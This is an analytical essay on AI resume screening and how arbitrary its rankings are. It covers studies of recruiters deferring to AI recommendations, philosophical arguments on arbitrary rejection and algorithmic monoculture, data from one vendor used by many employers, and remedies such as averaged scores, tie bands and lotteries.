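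But the researchers had roughly matched the applicants on education, experience and age, so the applicants differed mainly in gender, nationality or sexual orientation. When unbiased recruiters choose between two equally good people, their choices should look random. The AI agents' greater consistency is not a sign of better judgment either, because the applicants' qualifications differed so little.

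A fairer test of recruiters would use pairs of resumes with a known answer. In the closest study to this, by Roy and colleagues, human experts agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did better on resumes constructed by Castleman and colleagues, but nobody has published results for recruiters and the best models on the same pairs.

### What a resume leaves out

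Reading resumes better can only improve selection so much, because some of what determines fit is not on the resume. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* with 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed an interview with an AI system. One group of recruiters chose finalists from the resumes and a keyword-based score. A second group also saw a report on each applicant's AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group had chosen them.

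Only 29% of the finalists chosen from resumes and scores alone passed, compared with 46% of those chosen with the interview reports. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. Two of the four authors work at micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

Aka and colleagues also analyzed 4,372 earlier candidates. Given one candidate who passed the final interview and one who failed, a statistical model that used conventional information about candidates and jobs ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time for junior jobs and 78% of the time for more senior jobs. Adding the AI interview raised these figures to 79% and 86%. Junior applicants have short records, so a resume screener may do little better than chance at ranking them even if it reads every word correctly.

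Some resumes also contain false claims. In a second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications.

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a trial in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be working in the job after 30 days. People made all the hiring decisions, based on the interview and a standardized test. The trial suggests that AI can collect better evidence than a human interviewer, but it did not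 test whether software can rank resumes.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

At many employers, software ranks the applicants and a person makes the decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Such review corrects errors only if reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong.

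Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men of another race, and one was unqualified. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations to favor one race to a chosen degree.

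Without recommendations, participants favored the white candidates for high-status jobs in 49% of rounds. This rose to 90% when the recommendations favored only white candidates and fell to 9% when they favored only the other candidates. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

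Most of the participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. A more important limitation is that the four qualified candidates were equally good. Following a recommendation between equals costs the employer nothing in quality, and it is sensible for someone who thinks that the software has noticed something. The recommendations never favored the unqualified candidate, so the experiment does not show that people would follow software to a clearly worse choice. (They sometimes made that choice without any encouragement. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, and the researchers excluded those rounds as failures of attention.)

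Professional screeners also deferred to the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment. They agreed with its choice 60% of the time when they judged independently and 85% of the time when they knew what it had chosen. They were right to defer here, because the candidates they would have rejected did well. Adding their own ratings to the algorithm's score did not improve predictions of who would pass the interview.

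Deference can also reduce bias. In a field experiment by Mallory Avery and colleagues, evaluators who didn't see AI scores rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. Aka and colleagues cite research in which managers who overrode a job test's score hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected.

Human review probably helps least with close decisions. A recruiter will probably object if an obviously unqualified person is at the top of the list. But if the insurer's tool puts Dana one point ahead of Robin and the recruiter sees that order before reading the resumes, the recruiter's agreement is only weak evidence that Dana is the better candidate.

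## When an arbitrary ranking wrongs the applicant

If the recruiter relies on Dana's one-point lead, Robin is rejected, though another run of the software might have led the recruiter to reject Dana instead. That is bad luck for Robin, but whether anyone has wronged Robin depends on what employers owe applicants and on how many other employers would have made the same mistake.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

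People who call a decision arbitrary may mean that nobody could have predicted it, like a grade that changes from run to run. They may mean that no good reason supports it. Ranking applicants by the length of their surnames would be arbitrary in this sense, although anyone who knew the rule could predict the result. Or they may mean that an equally good method would have led to a different decision.

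The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman examine whether arbitrariness in the first two senses wrongs an applicant. Unpredictable decisions make it hard to plan, but that alone does not give applicants a right to predictable ones. A promise might give them that right. If the insurer's posting asks for Python and SQL, and Robin spends a weekend on the application for that reason, Robin can fairly object if the insurer ranks people by something else. But then the wrong lies in the misleading posting, and Robin's objection would be just as good if the hidden criterion were sensible.

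Whether a good reason supports a decision depends on whose purposes count. Employers don't normally hire for the benefit of applicants or the public, so Creel and Hellman judge the decision by the employer's own aims. One mistake doesn't make a decision arbitrary in this sense, because every tool makes mistakes and an employer acts reasonably if the evidence suggests that no available method would do better overall. A tool like Laya, which barely beat random scoring, would fail this test.

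### Equally accurate tools with different shortlists

The third meaning is the hardest to avoid because it applies even to tools that work well. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use that name for cases where several models equally accurate at a task differ in how they work or in what they predict for particular people. A developer makes many choices, such as which features to include, which past applicants to train on and which random numbers to start from. Different choices may yield a model that is about as accurate but treats some individuals differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of later research, describes the idea as a way to study arbitrariness through developers' choices.

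Suppose two tools screen the insurer's 1,000 applicants, each with a reliability of 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. Each tool picks 50 applicants, including about 31 of the 50 best, so the tools' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either list. But only about 25 names appear on both lists. Another 25 people would get an interview only with the first tool, and 25 more only with the second.

Credit scores show similar differences. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. Some of the gap may come from different records rather than different models.

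Black and colleagues expect multiplicity to grow as models become more sophisticated, at least while they remain far from perfect. Developers often improve accuracy by switching to more complex models, whose predictions for particular people depend more on chance differences in training. Greater accuracy should eventually remove disagreements between models, since two models that each get 2% of applicants wrong can disagree about at most 4%.

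An applicant who appears on only one of the two lists can ask why the insurer chose the tool that rejected them, and the insurer can't answer that it was more accurate. Black and colleagues call this a loss of justifiability. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which someone makes without thought or even without noticing there was a choice, from a random one, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. By their definition, an employer who accepts a vendor's default model has chosen arbitrarily, even if the model is excellent.

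The insurer could reply that it has to use some tool and that nobody is entitled to the one that favors them. This is a good reply to an individual, because 25 people would have the same complaint whichever tool the insurer picked. It is weaker if one tool treats a group worse, since the insurer could have avoided that harm without losing accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies using algorithms for employment, housing or credit should have a duty to look for such alternatives.

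### From one rejection to many

Creel and Hellman conclude that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule can wrong people when many employers apply it. Their argument has seven steps:

1. A hiring decision is arbitrary, in the sense closest to what applicants complain about, when the employer's method serves its own aims badly.
2. Nobody owes it to other people to pursue their own aims efficiently. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns may be foolish, but foolishness is not an injury to everyone else.
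3. So a single arbitrary rejection does not wrong the applicant, unless the employer has also done something else, such as breaking a promise or discriminating by race.
4. When many employers use the same tool, or tools built from the same data, one arbitrary rule can shut the same people out of many jobs.
5. Exclusion from a large part of the job market does serious damage to a person's life, so it needs a justification.
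6. An arbitrary rule has none, because it does not even serve the employers. A rule that does serve them has some justification, though perhaps not enough.
7. Therefore arbitrary exclusion on this scale wrongs the people it shuts out. The remedy should stop the same error from repeating across employers, which matters more than removing every arbitrary rule.

In an earlier example, the insurer's five self-taught engineers happened to be weak, so its model underrated every self-taught applicant. Creel and Hellman would regard Robin's rejection as mainly the insurer's loss if only that insurer uses the model, but Robin has a complaint if a vendor sells it to every insurer in the country.

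A critic of the second step might say that employers should at least treat like cases alike, and that Dana and Robin fit the job equally well. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only relative to a purpose. Two people who would do a job equally well are alike for the purpose of finding good workers, so treating them differently is just another way of serving that purpose badly.

The exception for promises may apply more widely than Creel and Hellman allow. Employers publish requirements, invite people to spend hours on applications, and tell rejected candidates that others were a better match. If such statements oblige employers to compare applicants on the stated requirements, an employer whose tool ignores those requirements wrongs Robin, even if no other employer uses the tool. Creel and Hellman are unsure whether an applicant's reliance on a posting is usually enough to bind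 the employer, and much of the disagreement about single rejections is over this question.

Black and colleagues argue that arbitrariness can matter even when applicants have other options. They point to two American laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which require lenders to explain a refusal whether or not another lender would approve the applicant. Creel and Hellman think that explanations serve other purposes, such as exposing racial discrimination, correcting false records and helping people do better next time. The laws are compatible with both views.

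The fifth step faces a different objection, which is that no employer owes Robin a particular job, so each of the ten employers was free to turn Robin down. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because the complaint is about the whole set of options open to Robin. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's concept of a bottleneck, a decision point that controls access to many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and few people can get around it. The paper describes a society in which only warriors live well and one test at the age of 16 selects them. Even if every child has had the same training, a gifted craftsman can object that there is only one way to succeed.

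On this view, a severe bottleneck can be unjust even when each decision is accurate. It is unclear who has the duty to fix it. An employer might not know which tools its competitors use, so the responsibility seems to fall mainly on vendors and regulators.

### Ten employers

Suppose Robin is qualified for a job at each of ten companies, and each company has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting Robin. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject Robin is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one tool that gives Robin the same result every time, that chance is 30 percent.

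| Separate tools behind the ten employers | Chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant | People excluded, per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300,000 |
| 2 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 2,430 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6 |

The tools are equally accurate in every row. An applicant can expect three wrongful rejections out of ten, and a million applicants would receive three million in total. The rows differ only in how the rejections are spread. With one tool, 300,000 people get ten each and the other 700,000 get none.

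Some markets have few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from HireVue. Customers of one vendor don't necessarily share a model. At pymetrics, only 42 of 555 models served positions at more than one company. Separate models can still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured the ratio of how often every model failed the same person to how often this would happen if failures were unrelated. Training on the same data consistently raised this ratio on three datasets. Building models on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

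A shared tool can also make different errors for each employer. If an LLM screener scores each application anew and its errors are pure run-to-run noise, ten employers who use it give Robin ten separate chances, as in the last row of the table. If the vendor stores Robin's first score and reuses it, Robin has only one chance, as in the first row. Reusing the score makes the results more consistent but no more accurate, and it's much worse for a qualified applicant whose first score happened to be low.

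Running the tool again for each employer helps only to the extent that its errors are random. Suppose the tool misreads a quarter of qualified applicants and rejects them 90 percent of the time, while it rejects the other qualified applicants 10 percent of the time. The average rejection rate is still 30 percent, but about 35 percent of the misread group, or 8.7 percent of all qualified applicants, would now be rejected by all ten employers, even with a new run each time.

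Independent errors are also little help to someone who can't apply widely. With two applications, the chance of two wrongful rejections is 9 percent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that separate tools favor people who send more applications, and that these people tend to have more money.

One advantage of a repeated mistake is that somebody can find it. If a shared parser overlooks freelance work listed under "Projects", Robin can fix all ten applications by changing the heading, whereas random errors leave nothing to correct. An auditor also has only one tool to examine. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to trace to a single ranking than to the interaction of many. But a repeated mistake is easier for Robin to fix only if Robin learns of it, and someone with ten unexplained rejections may conclude that they aren't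 good enough.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

In the ten-employer example, employers accept every qualified applicant they don't reject by mistake, no matter how many there are. Hedden and Raghavan object that many arguments against shared tools depend on this assumption without stating it. Of a million qualified applicants, all but six get at least one acceptance when the errors are independent, but only 700,000 do when the errors are fully shared. If there are only 700,000 jobs, 300,000 applicants will go without one in either case.

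Rejection by one employer also doesn't have to mean rejection by all. Suppose two companies hire one person each and both rank Dana first, Robin second and a third applicant, Sam, last. The first company hires Dana, so the second hires Robin. If the rankings were random, each of the three would have a one-in-three chance of not being hired, whether or not the companies shared a ranking.

This reply is strong if the complaint is about jobs but weaker if it is about interviews, because a fixed cutoff such as the one pymetrics used passes everyone who scores above it, however many there are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from practice and encouragement. An interview also gives the employer a chance to notice that a score was wrong, but if there is only one opening, hiring that applicant means someone else doesn't get the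 job.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared tool would keep the same people out of work year after year, because a decent tool responds to new experience and credentials, and because separate tools can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one company ranks Dana, Robin and Sam in that order and another ranks them in reverse. Robin comes second at both and misses out, and the same thing happens if both companies reverse their rankings the next year. The example is sound, but some of the features that count against people like Robin, such as the eight-month gap on Robin's resume, change slowly or not at all, so a shared tool might still exclude them year after year.

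Another version of the complaint concerns chances. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants' claims are unequal, because some are better qualified. Even if fairness called for chances of 90 and 10 percent, always choosing the stronger candidate would come closer to this than a coin flip would. But near the cutoff, a coin flip can come closer. Dana and Robin have equal claims, so Broome's principle gives each a 50 percent chance, and a rule that always picks Dana is as far from that as possible.

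Because the number of jobs is fixed, shared tools also benefit some applicants. When every employer agrees on the best candidates, those candidates get offers from all of them and can take the job they like most.

### A better ranking that leaves employers worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why employers may keep using a shared tool even if it leads to worse hires. In the paper's model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use either its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other employer's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking.

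Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either employer. The correct order is the likeliest ranking. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. This is the Mallows model, one of two that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. With these numbers, which are only an illustration, recruiters put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. An employer's hire is then worth, on average:

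| | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses recruiters | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

The employer does better with the algorithm whatever the competitor does. The same is true of the competitor, so both adopt it and get 123.9 each. If both had kept their recruiters, they would have got 124.1 each.

The loss comes from the second hire. If both employers use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used an independent ranking instead, it could take that ranking's first choice, unless the other employer had already hired that person. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. An employer that adopts the algorithm also takes the best candidate more often when it hires first, which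 leaves a weaker pool for its competitor.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The effect is small in their examples: the loss is about 4% in one, and in another, with three employers, the average value of a hire falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, both employers gain from sharing it. In another standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. Under one type of noise with 15 candidates, an independent ranking was worse for the second employer than a shared one of equal accuracy.

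Hedden and Raghavan add that the model assumes the recruiters' errors are independent, although people share many prejudices, for instance about accents and looks. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates and as much noise as in the insurer's example, they also tested a shared tool that averages all the employers' estimates. The averaging tool chose the best candidates, separate tools came close behind, and an ordinary shared tool came last. But employers would have to pool their evidence to build such a tool, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible.

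They are more worried that a shared tool may stop collecting information about unfamiliar candidates. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform skip Robin's profile, the platform may count this as evidence of low quality and stop showing the profile to others. In simulations where each user chose whichever of two options had the better record so far, groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often than one group that shared all its information.

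### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to test whether the same people are rejected everywhere in practice. The records cover 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Most people applied once, but more than half a million applied several times. About 10% of those who applied to four positions received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

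Both figures are far higher than chance would produce. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every decision were independent and had this chance of rejection, about 3% of people would fail at all four positions and about 0.02% at all ten. (This is a rough check. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, and their baseline was also well below what they observed.)

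Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Different models then scored the same results, so one bad session could affect all of that person's pymetrics applications for most of a year. In 142 pairs of employers, the two shared at least one model, but few people applied to both.

Applying more widely would have made applicants less likely to be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

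For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently, and the researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to relying on one vendor. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the earlier experiment deliberately made its resumes equally appealing. No applicant was weak enough for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, and competent employers would often agree about the weakest even if they didn't share a vendor.

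Under the error model, this effect can be large. Suppose ten employers want the same kind of worker and use ten separate tools, each with a reliability of 0.8 and unrelated errors. If each tool rejects 41.8 percent of applicants, about 17 percent of applicants would be rejected by all ten, more than four times the 4 percent in the pymetrics data. Most of these people would have low fit. Real positions differ more than the ones in this example, so 17 percent is not a forecast, but it shows that a rate far above chance is not evidence of a shared mistake.

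Some people also deserve to be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality or the models' validity. The assessments were games rather than resumes, so the 4% can't be applied to resume screeners, which may share more or fewer errors.

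The data give firmer support to a complaint about race. For 10.6% of positions, the models recommended Black applicants less than four-fifths as often as the most recommended group, a gap large enough for American regulators to investigate. Pooling all positions hid this. A person whom every tool rejects for being self-taught has no comparable protection, because discrimination law covers only certain characteristics. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) raises the open legal question of what happens when a widely used model harms particular people without discriminating against any protected group.

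To find out how many of the 4% were mistakes, employers would have to interview some of the people every model rejected. In Cowgill's experiment, one company interviewed applicants its recruiters would have turned away, but nobody seems to have done the same for people rejected by one vendor's models at several companies.

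## Ways to make rankings less arbitrary

An employer that wants a less arbitrary ranking first has to know which error it is trying to remove. Rerunning a tool won't remove a penalty for self-teaching, for example, and random sampling can still change the ranking when university names are hidden.

### Averaging several scores

The simplest remedy for noise is to score each resume several times and use the average. If the errors are independent, averaging k scores divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance of fit alone. If a single score has a reliability of r, the average has a reliability of

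r_k = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose fit and error both have a variance of 100, so that r is 0.5. Averaging four runs cuts the error variance to 25, and reliability rises to 100/125, or 0.8. Later runs add less, so reaching 0.95 takes 19 runs.

Four runs cost about four times as much as one, but four runs of a cheap model may still cost less than one run of an expensive model with similar reliability. In the test by Ul Haq and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna had a run-to-run reliability of 0.942. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four of its runs would raise that to 0.985, almost the same as a single run of GPT-6.1 Sol (0.987).

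The formula covers only errors that change from one run to the next. Suppose the error variance of 100 consists of 40 from run-to-run noise, 40 from wording, and 20 from an unjustified preference for certain schools and employers.

| What the employer does | Left from runs | Left from wording | Left from pedigree | Share of variation due to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each resume once | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
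| Averages four runs on the same resume | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.59 |
| Averages four rewordings, each scored once | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Also hides school and employer names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |

A vendor that estimated reliability by rerunning its tool would miss this limit. It would report that reliability rose from 0.80 with one run to 0.94 with four, but the share of score variance due to fit would rise only from 0.50 to 0.59.

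The third row requires several versions of each resume. A language model could write them, but Pappalardo's rewriting models invented much of what they wrote, so the employer would need an automatic check like the one Chen and Xiao used. Rewording also can't supply information that the original resume leaves out.

Averaging across different models removes some errors that reruns repeat. In Sunkavalli's essay data, consistent differences between essays made up about 72% of the variation in scores, excluding differences in how strict each model was overall. Averaging four runs of one model would raise this to 78%, and more runs could not raise it above 80%. Averaging one run from each of four models would raise it to 91%. This would not remove errors that all the models share, and their shared preference for model-written text is probably one of them.

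### Expected-value scoring

Expected-value scoring removes sampling noise with a single call to an LLM screener. Instead of drawing one grade, it averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probabilities the model computes for them. If the model gives a probability of 50% to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 20% to a 3, the score is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.3. An employer would get the same number by averaging an unlimited number of runs at a temperature of 1.

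The method also avoids a problem with temperature 0. In an earlier example, the model gave almost equal probability to grades of 84 and 78 for both Dana and Robin, and a trivial difference between their resumes put Dana six points ahead on every run. If the probability of an 84 is 51% for Dana and 49% for Robin, their expected scores are 81.06 and 80.94. Dana still comes first in a sorted list, but the 0.12-point gap is too small to suggest a real difference.

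Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, describe how the job site Indeed uses this method to suggest candidates to recruiters. In a live test, Indeed randomly assigned employers to the new ranker or to its old scoring rule, in which a model judged each requirement separately and software added up the results with hand-set weights. The new ranker cut the proportion of poor matches by 27% (95% interval 20% to 35%). Employers also kept more of the candidates they reviewed, a relative gain of 7% (5% to 9%). The second result is better evidence because a language model, not employers, decided which matches were poor. But the new ranker also used a model that Indeed had trained on 200,000 labeled examples, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from expected-value scoring.

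Removing sampling noise did not make close decisions accurate. The new ranker put a candidate with the top grade above one with the lowest grade 88% of the time, but for several pairs of neighboring grades it got the order right only about 61% to 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguity in the grades themselves. This is plausible, but they did not have people regrade the candidates to check.

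Some providers do not reveal the probabilities, so Wang and colleagues could not apply the method to GPT-5.4. If a model writes comments before it gives a grade, the comments can still vary from run to run, so the calculation removes only the noise in the final grading step.

### Fixed fields and hidden names

To reduce the effect of presentation, a tool can first extract a candidate's qualifications into fixed fields, such as years of work with databases, and then score only the fields. Polished writing or an odd layout then can't directly affect the scoring step. The score also leaves out anything that has no field, such as how well Robin's stock database worked. Mistakes in extraction remain and will affect the score every time.

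Chen and Xiao included a scorer of this kind, which matched phrases from the job requirements and counted years of experience. It ordered every pair correctly and never changed a decision when the presentation changed. They point out that this result was guaranteed because they had built the resumes from the same phrases, so it is not evidence that extraction works on real resumes.

Indeed's old scoring rule is closer to a real trial, since it also reduced a candidate to a list of separate judgments. For neighboring grades, it got the order right only about 51% of the time, partly because the grades also reflected whether the job suited the candidate, which the rule ignored. In a simulation that looked only at the employer's requirements, the new ranker improved a standard measure of ranking quality by only 3%. Still, adding up points is a problem when the law requires a license for a job,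 because no number of points for other skills should make up for lacking it.

A tool can guard against qualifications that the model makes up by requiring it to quote the passage that supports each one, then searching the document for the quotation. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this on 216 invented interview answers. Six of 648 judgments failed the check, and the share of the tool's decisions that differed from reference decisions fell only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.1%. The check can't detect when a model misunderstands a real quotation.

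Hiding school and employer names removes a tool's preference for them, along with any information they provide about fit. This reduces the error only if the tool was giving a name more than twice the weight it deserved. In an earlier example, graduates of Dana's university deserved a bonus of 0.6 points and the tool gave them 3. Hiding the name replaces an excess of 2.4 points with a shortfall of 0.6. The hiring effect that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache measured was about twice the justified bonus if the rest of the evidence had a reliability of 0.8, so hiding the name would replace an excess with a shortfall of about the same size. At a reliability of 0.5, hiding the name would make the error larger.

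*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, describes the best-known trial of hiding applicants' identities from human recruiters. French firms that had volunteered for the trial became less likely to interview minority candidates when resumes were anonymous. One explanation is that these firms had been making allowances for weak points in minority candidates' resumes, which they couldn't do when the resumes were anonymous. Robin could lose a similar allowance if an employer hides the warehouse's name and a recruiter can no longer tell why a programmer has such an unusual history. Nobody seems to have published a trial that hid school and employer names from an automated screener and then compared the job performance of the people hired.

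### Treating close scores as ties

Even if some measurement error remains, an employer can avoid relying on small score differences by grouping scores into bands and treating all scores within a band as equal. The width of a band depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

Each of the insurer's scores has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. One common rule treats two scores as tied unless they differ by more than 1.96 times that, or 13.9 points. If two candidates were equally good, chance would produce a larger gap only 5% of the time. But the rule is so demanding that, of the insurer's 1,000 applicants, it would tie the person in 50th place with almost 300 people below the cutoff.

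A more practical choice is a band of one standard error on each side of the cutoff of 68.4, from 63.4 to 73.4. About 18 applicants score above the band and advance. Another 97 fall inside it and compete for the remaining 32 places. The other 885 are rejected, although a few are probably good enough.

The employer should calculate the band from measured error instead of asking the model which candidates are tied, because Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably abstain when candidates are equally qualified. The measurement should include reworded resumes, or the band will be too narrow.

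A recruiter could then read the 97 resumes, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. The recruiter should not see the scores before reading, because people tend to follow a recommendation when candidates are close.

A tool can also refer a case to a person when its decisions are inconsistent. Alsayed tested this with three versions of each interview answer. If the versions meant the same thing but the tool's decisions on them differed, it left all three undecided. In one round, this rule withheld 26 decisions, of which 11 had differed from the reference decisions. In the final test it withheld 11, of which ten had agreed with the reference. Each of these ten came from a group in which the tool had accepted two versions and was undecided about the third. The rule therefore sent more apparently sound decisions to review than doubtful ones. This comparison is itself uncertain,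 because AI helped produce the reference decisions and nobody checked them independently.

Abstaining can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. The simplest scorer in the test disagreed with the reference on only 2% of its decisions, the lowest rate of the four methods, but it left 29% of the answers undecided. A vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor also states how many candidates the tool left undecided.

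### Drawing lots

An employer without eight hours to spare could draw lots among the candidates in the band. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that fair allocation with machine learning often requires randomness, because a fixed ranking does not account for everyone's claims. Their argument applies most directly to people like Dana and Robin, who have equal claims that a tool cannot tell apart.

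In the insurer's band, each of the 97 candidates would have a 33 percent chance of getting one of the 32 places. The average fit of the 50 people who advance would fall from about 68.5 to 66.8. Choosing 50 people at random from the whole pool would give an average of 50, so the lottery would lose about a tenth of the tool's improvement over random selection. A narrower band, 2 points on each side of the cutoff, would leave 37 people competing for 16 places and lower the average by only 0.3 points.

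This loss is the main objection to lotteries, because a small difference in scores is still weak evidence of which candidate is better. Suppose Dana scores 71 and Robin 66, and the insurer knows nothing else about them. Under the error model, there is a 74 percent chance that Dana is the better candidate, but an equal lottery would give both the same odds. The insurer could give higher scorers better odds, which would reduce the loss of fit but be harder to explain to applicants.

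A second objection is that a lottery leaves bias in place. If the tool takes six points off every self-taught applicant, someone who would otherwise have scored 66 gets 60 and never enters the draw. The lottery also has cutoffs. An applicant with 63.3 has no chance, while one with 63.5 has a 33 percent chance. That jump is smaller than at an ordinary cutoff, where a similar gap can be the difference between rejection and selection.

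Applicants might also feel that an employer that draws lots has not taken them seriously. The ranking slightly favors better candidates even near the cutoff, so a defender of drawing lots would overstate the case by calling the ranking a hidden lottery. A better defense is that the employer can tell applicants truthfully how it made the decision, and no longer has to tell Robin that someone else was a better match when it doesn't know that.

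Lotteries have another advantage when many employers share a tool. Suppose ten employers use the same scores and Robin falls in the band at each of them. If they all use a fixed cutoff just above Robin's score, all ten reject Robin. If each employer instead runs its own lottery and Robin has a 33 percent chance in each, the probability that all ten reject Robin is about 2 percent.

The draw also lets the employer check whether higher scorers really do better, because it interviews candidates who scored 64 and candidates who scored 73 without favoring either. A bonus for candidates whose quality is uncertain, such as the one Li and colleagues tested, also helps an employer learn, but mainly about unfamiliar backgrounds.

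### Work samples and structured interviews

All the remedies so far use the same resume, so none can supply facts that it leaves out. To get those facts, the employer has to collect other evidence. In a work sample, candidates do a small part of the job. For example, the insurer could give applicants a damaged table of claims records and ask them to write a program that repairs it. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and interviewers grade the answers on a fixed scale.

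*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, combined decades of studies that compared such methods with later job performance. The average correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of job experience. The formula for random pairs implies that a structured interview would rank the better of two candidates higher about 64% of the time, a work sample 61% and years of experience 52%.

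These correlations are far below the 0.89 between scores and fit in the insurer's example, partly because performance also depends on managers, colleagues and luck. The example's reliability of 0.8 is a convenient assumption. If real resume scores are much less reliable, more of the order near the cutoff is arbitrary than the calculations suggest. The low correlation for years of experience also matters for Robin, because many tools score it.

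The new methods have errors too, because interviewers disagree and a candidate can have a bad day. But these errors should be mostly unrelated to those in a resume score, so combining these methods with the score is more informative than rerunning the resume screening tool.

Cost is the main obstacle. Interviewing all 1,000 applicants for half an hour each would take 500 hours, while interviewing only the 97 people in the band would take about 49. Once the insurer has written the exercise, a two-hour work sample costs it less than interviews. But the 97 candidates would spend a total of 194 hours on it, usually unpaid, and people with jobs or children may not have the time. Candidates can also use a chatbot to do an exercise at home, just as they can for a tailored cover letter. Supervising the exercise avoids this but costs more.

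An AI interview, such as the one that Aka and colleagues tested, is a cheaper option, although their estimate of its benefit was imprecise.

### What American law requires

The law requires few of these remedies. American law on hiring tools mostly concerns differences between groups, so a tool's errors become legally relevant only after it has selected one group less often than another.

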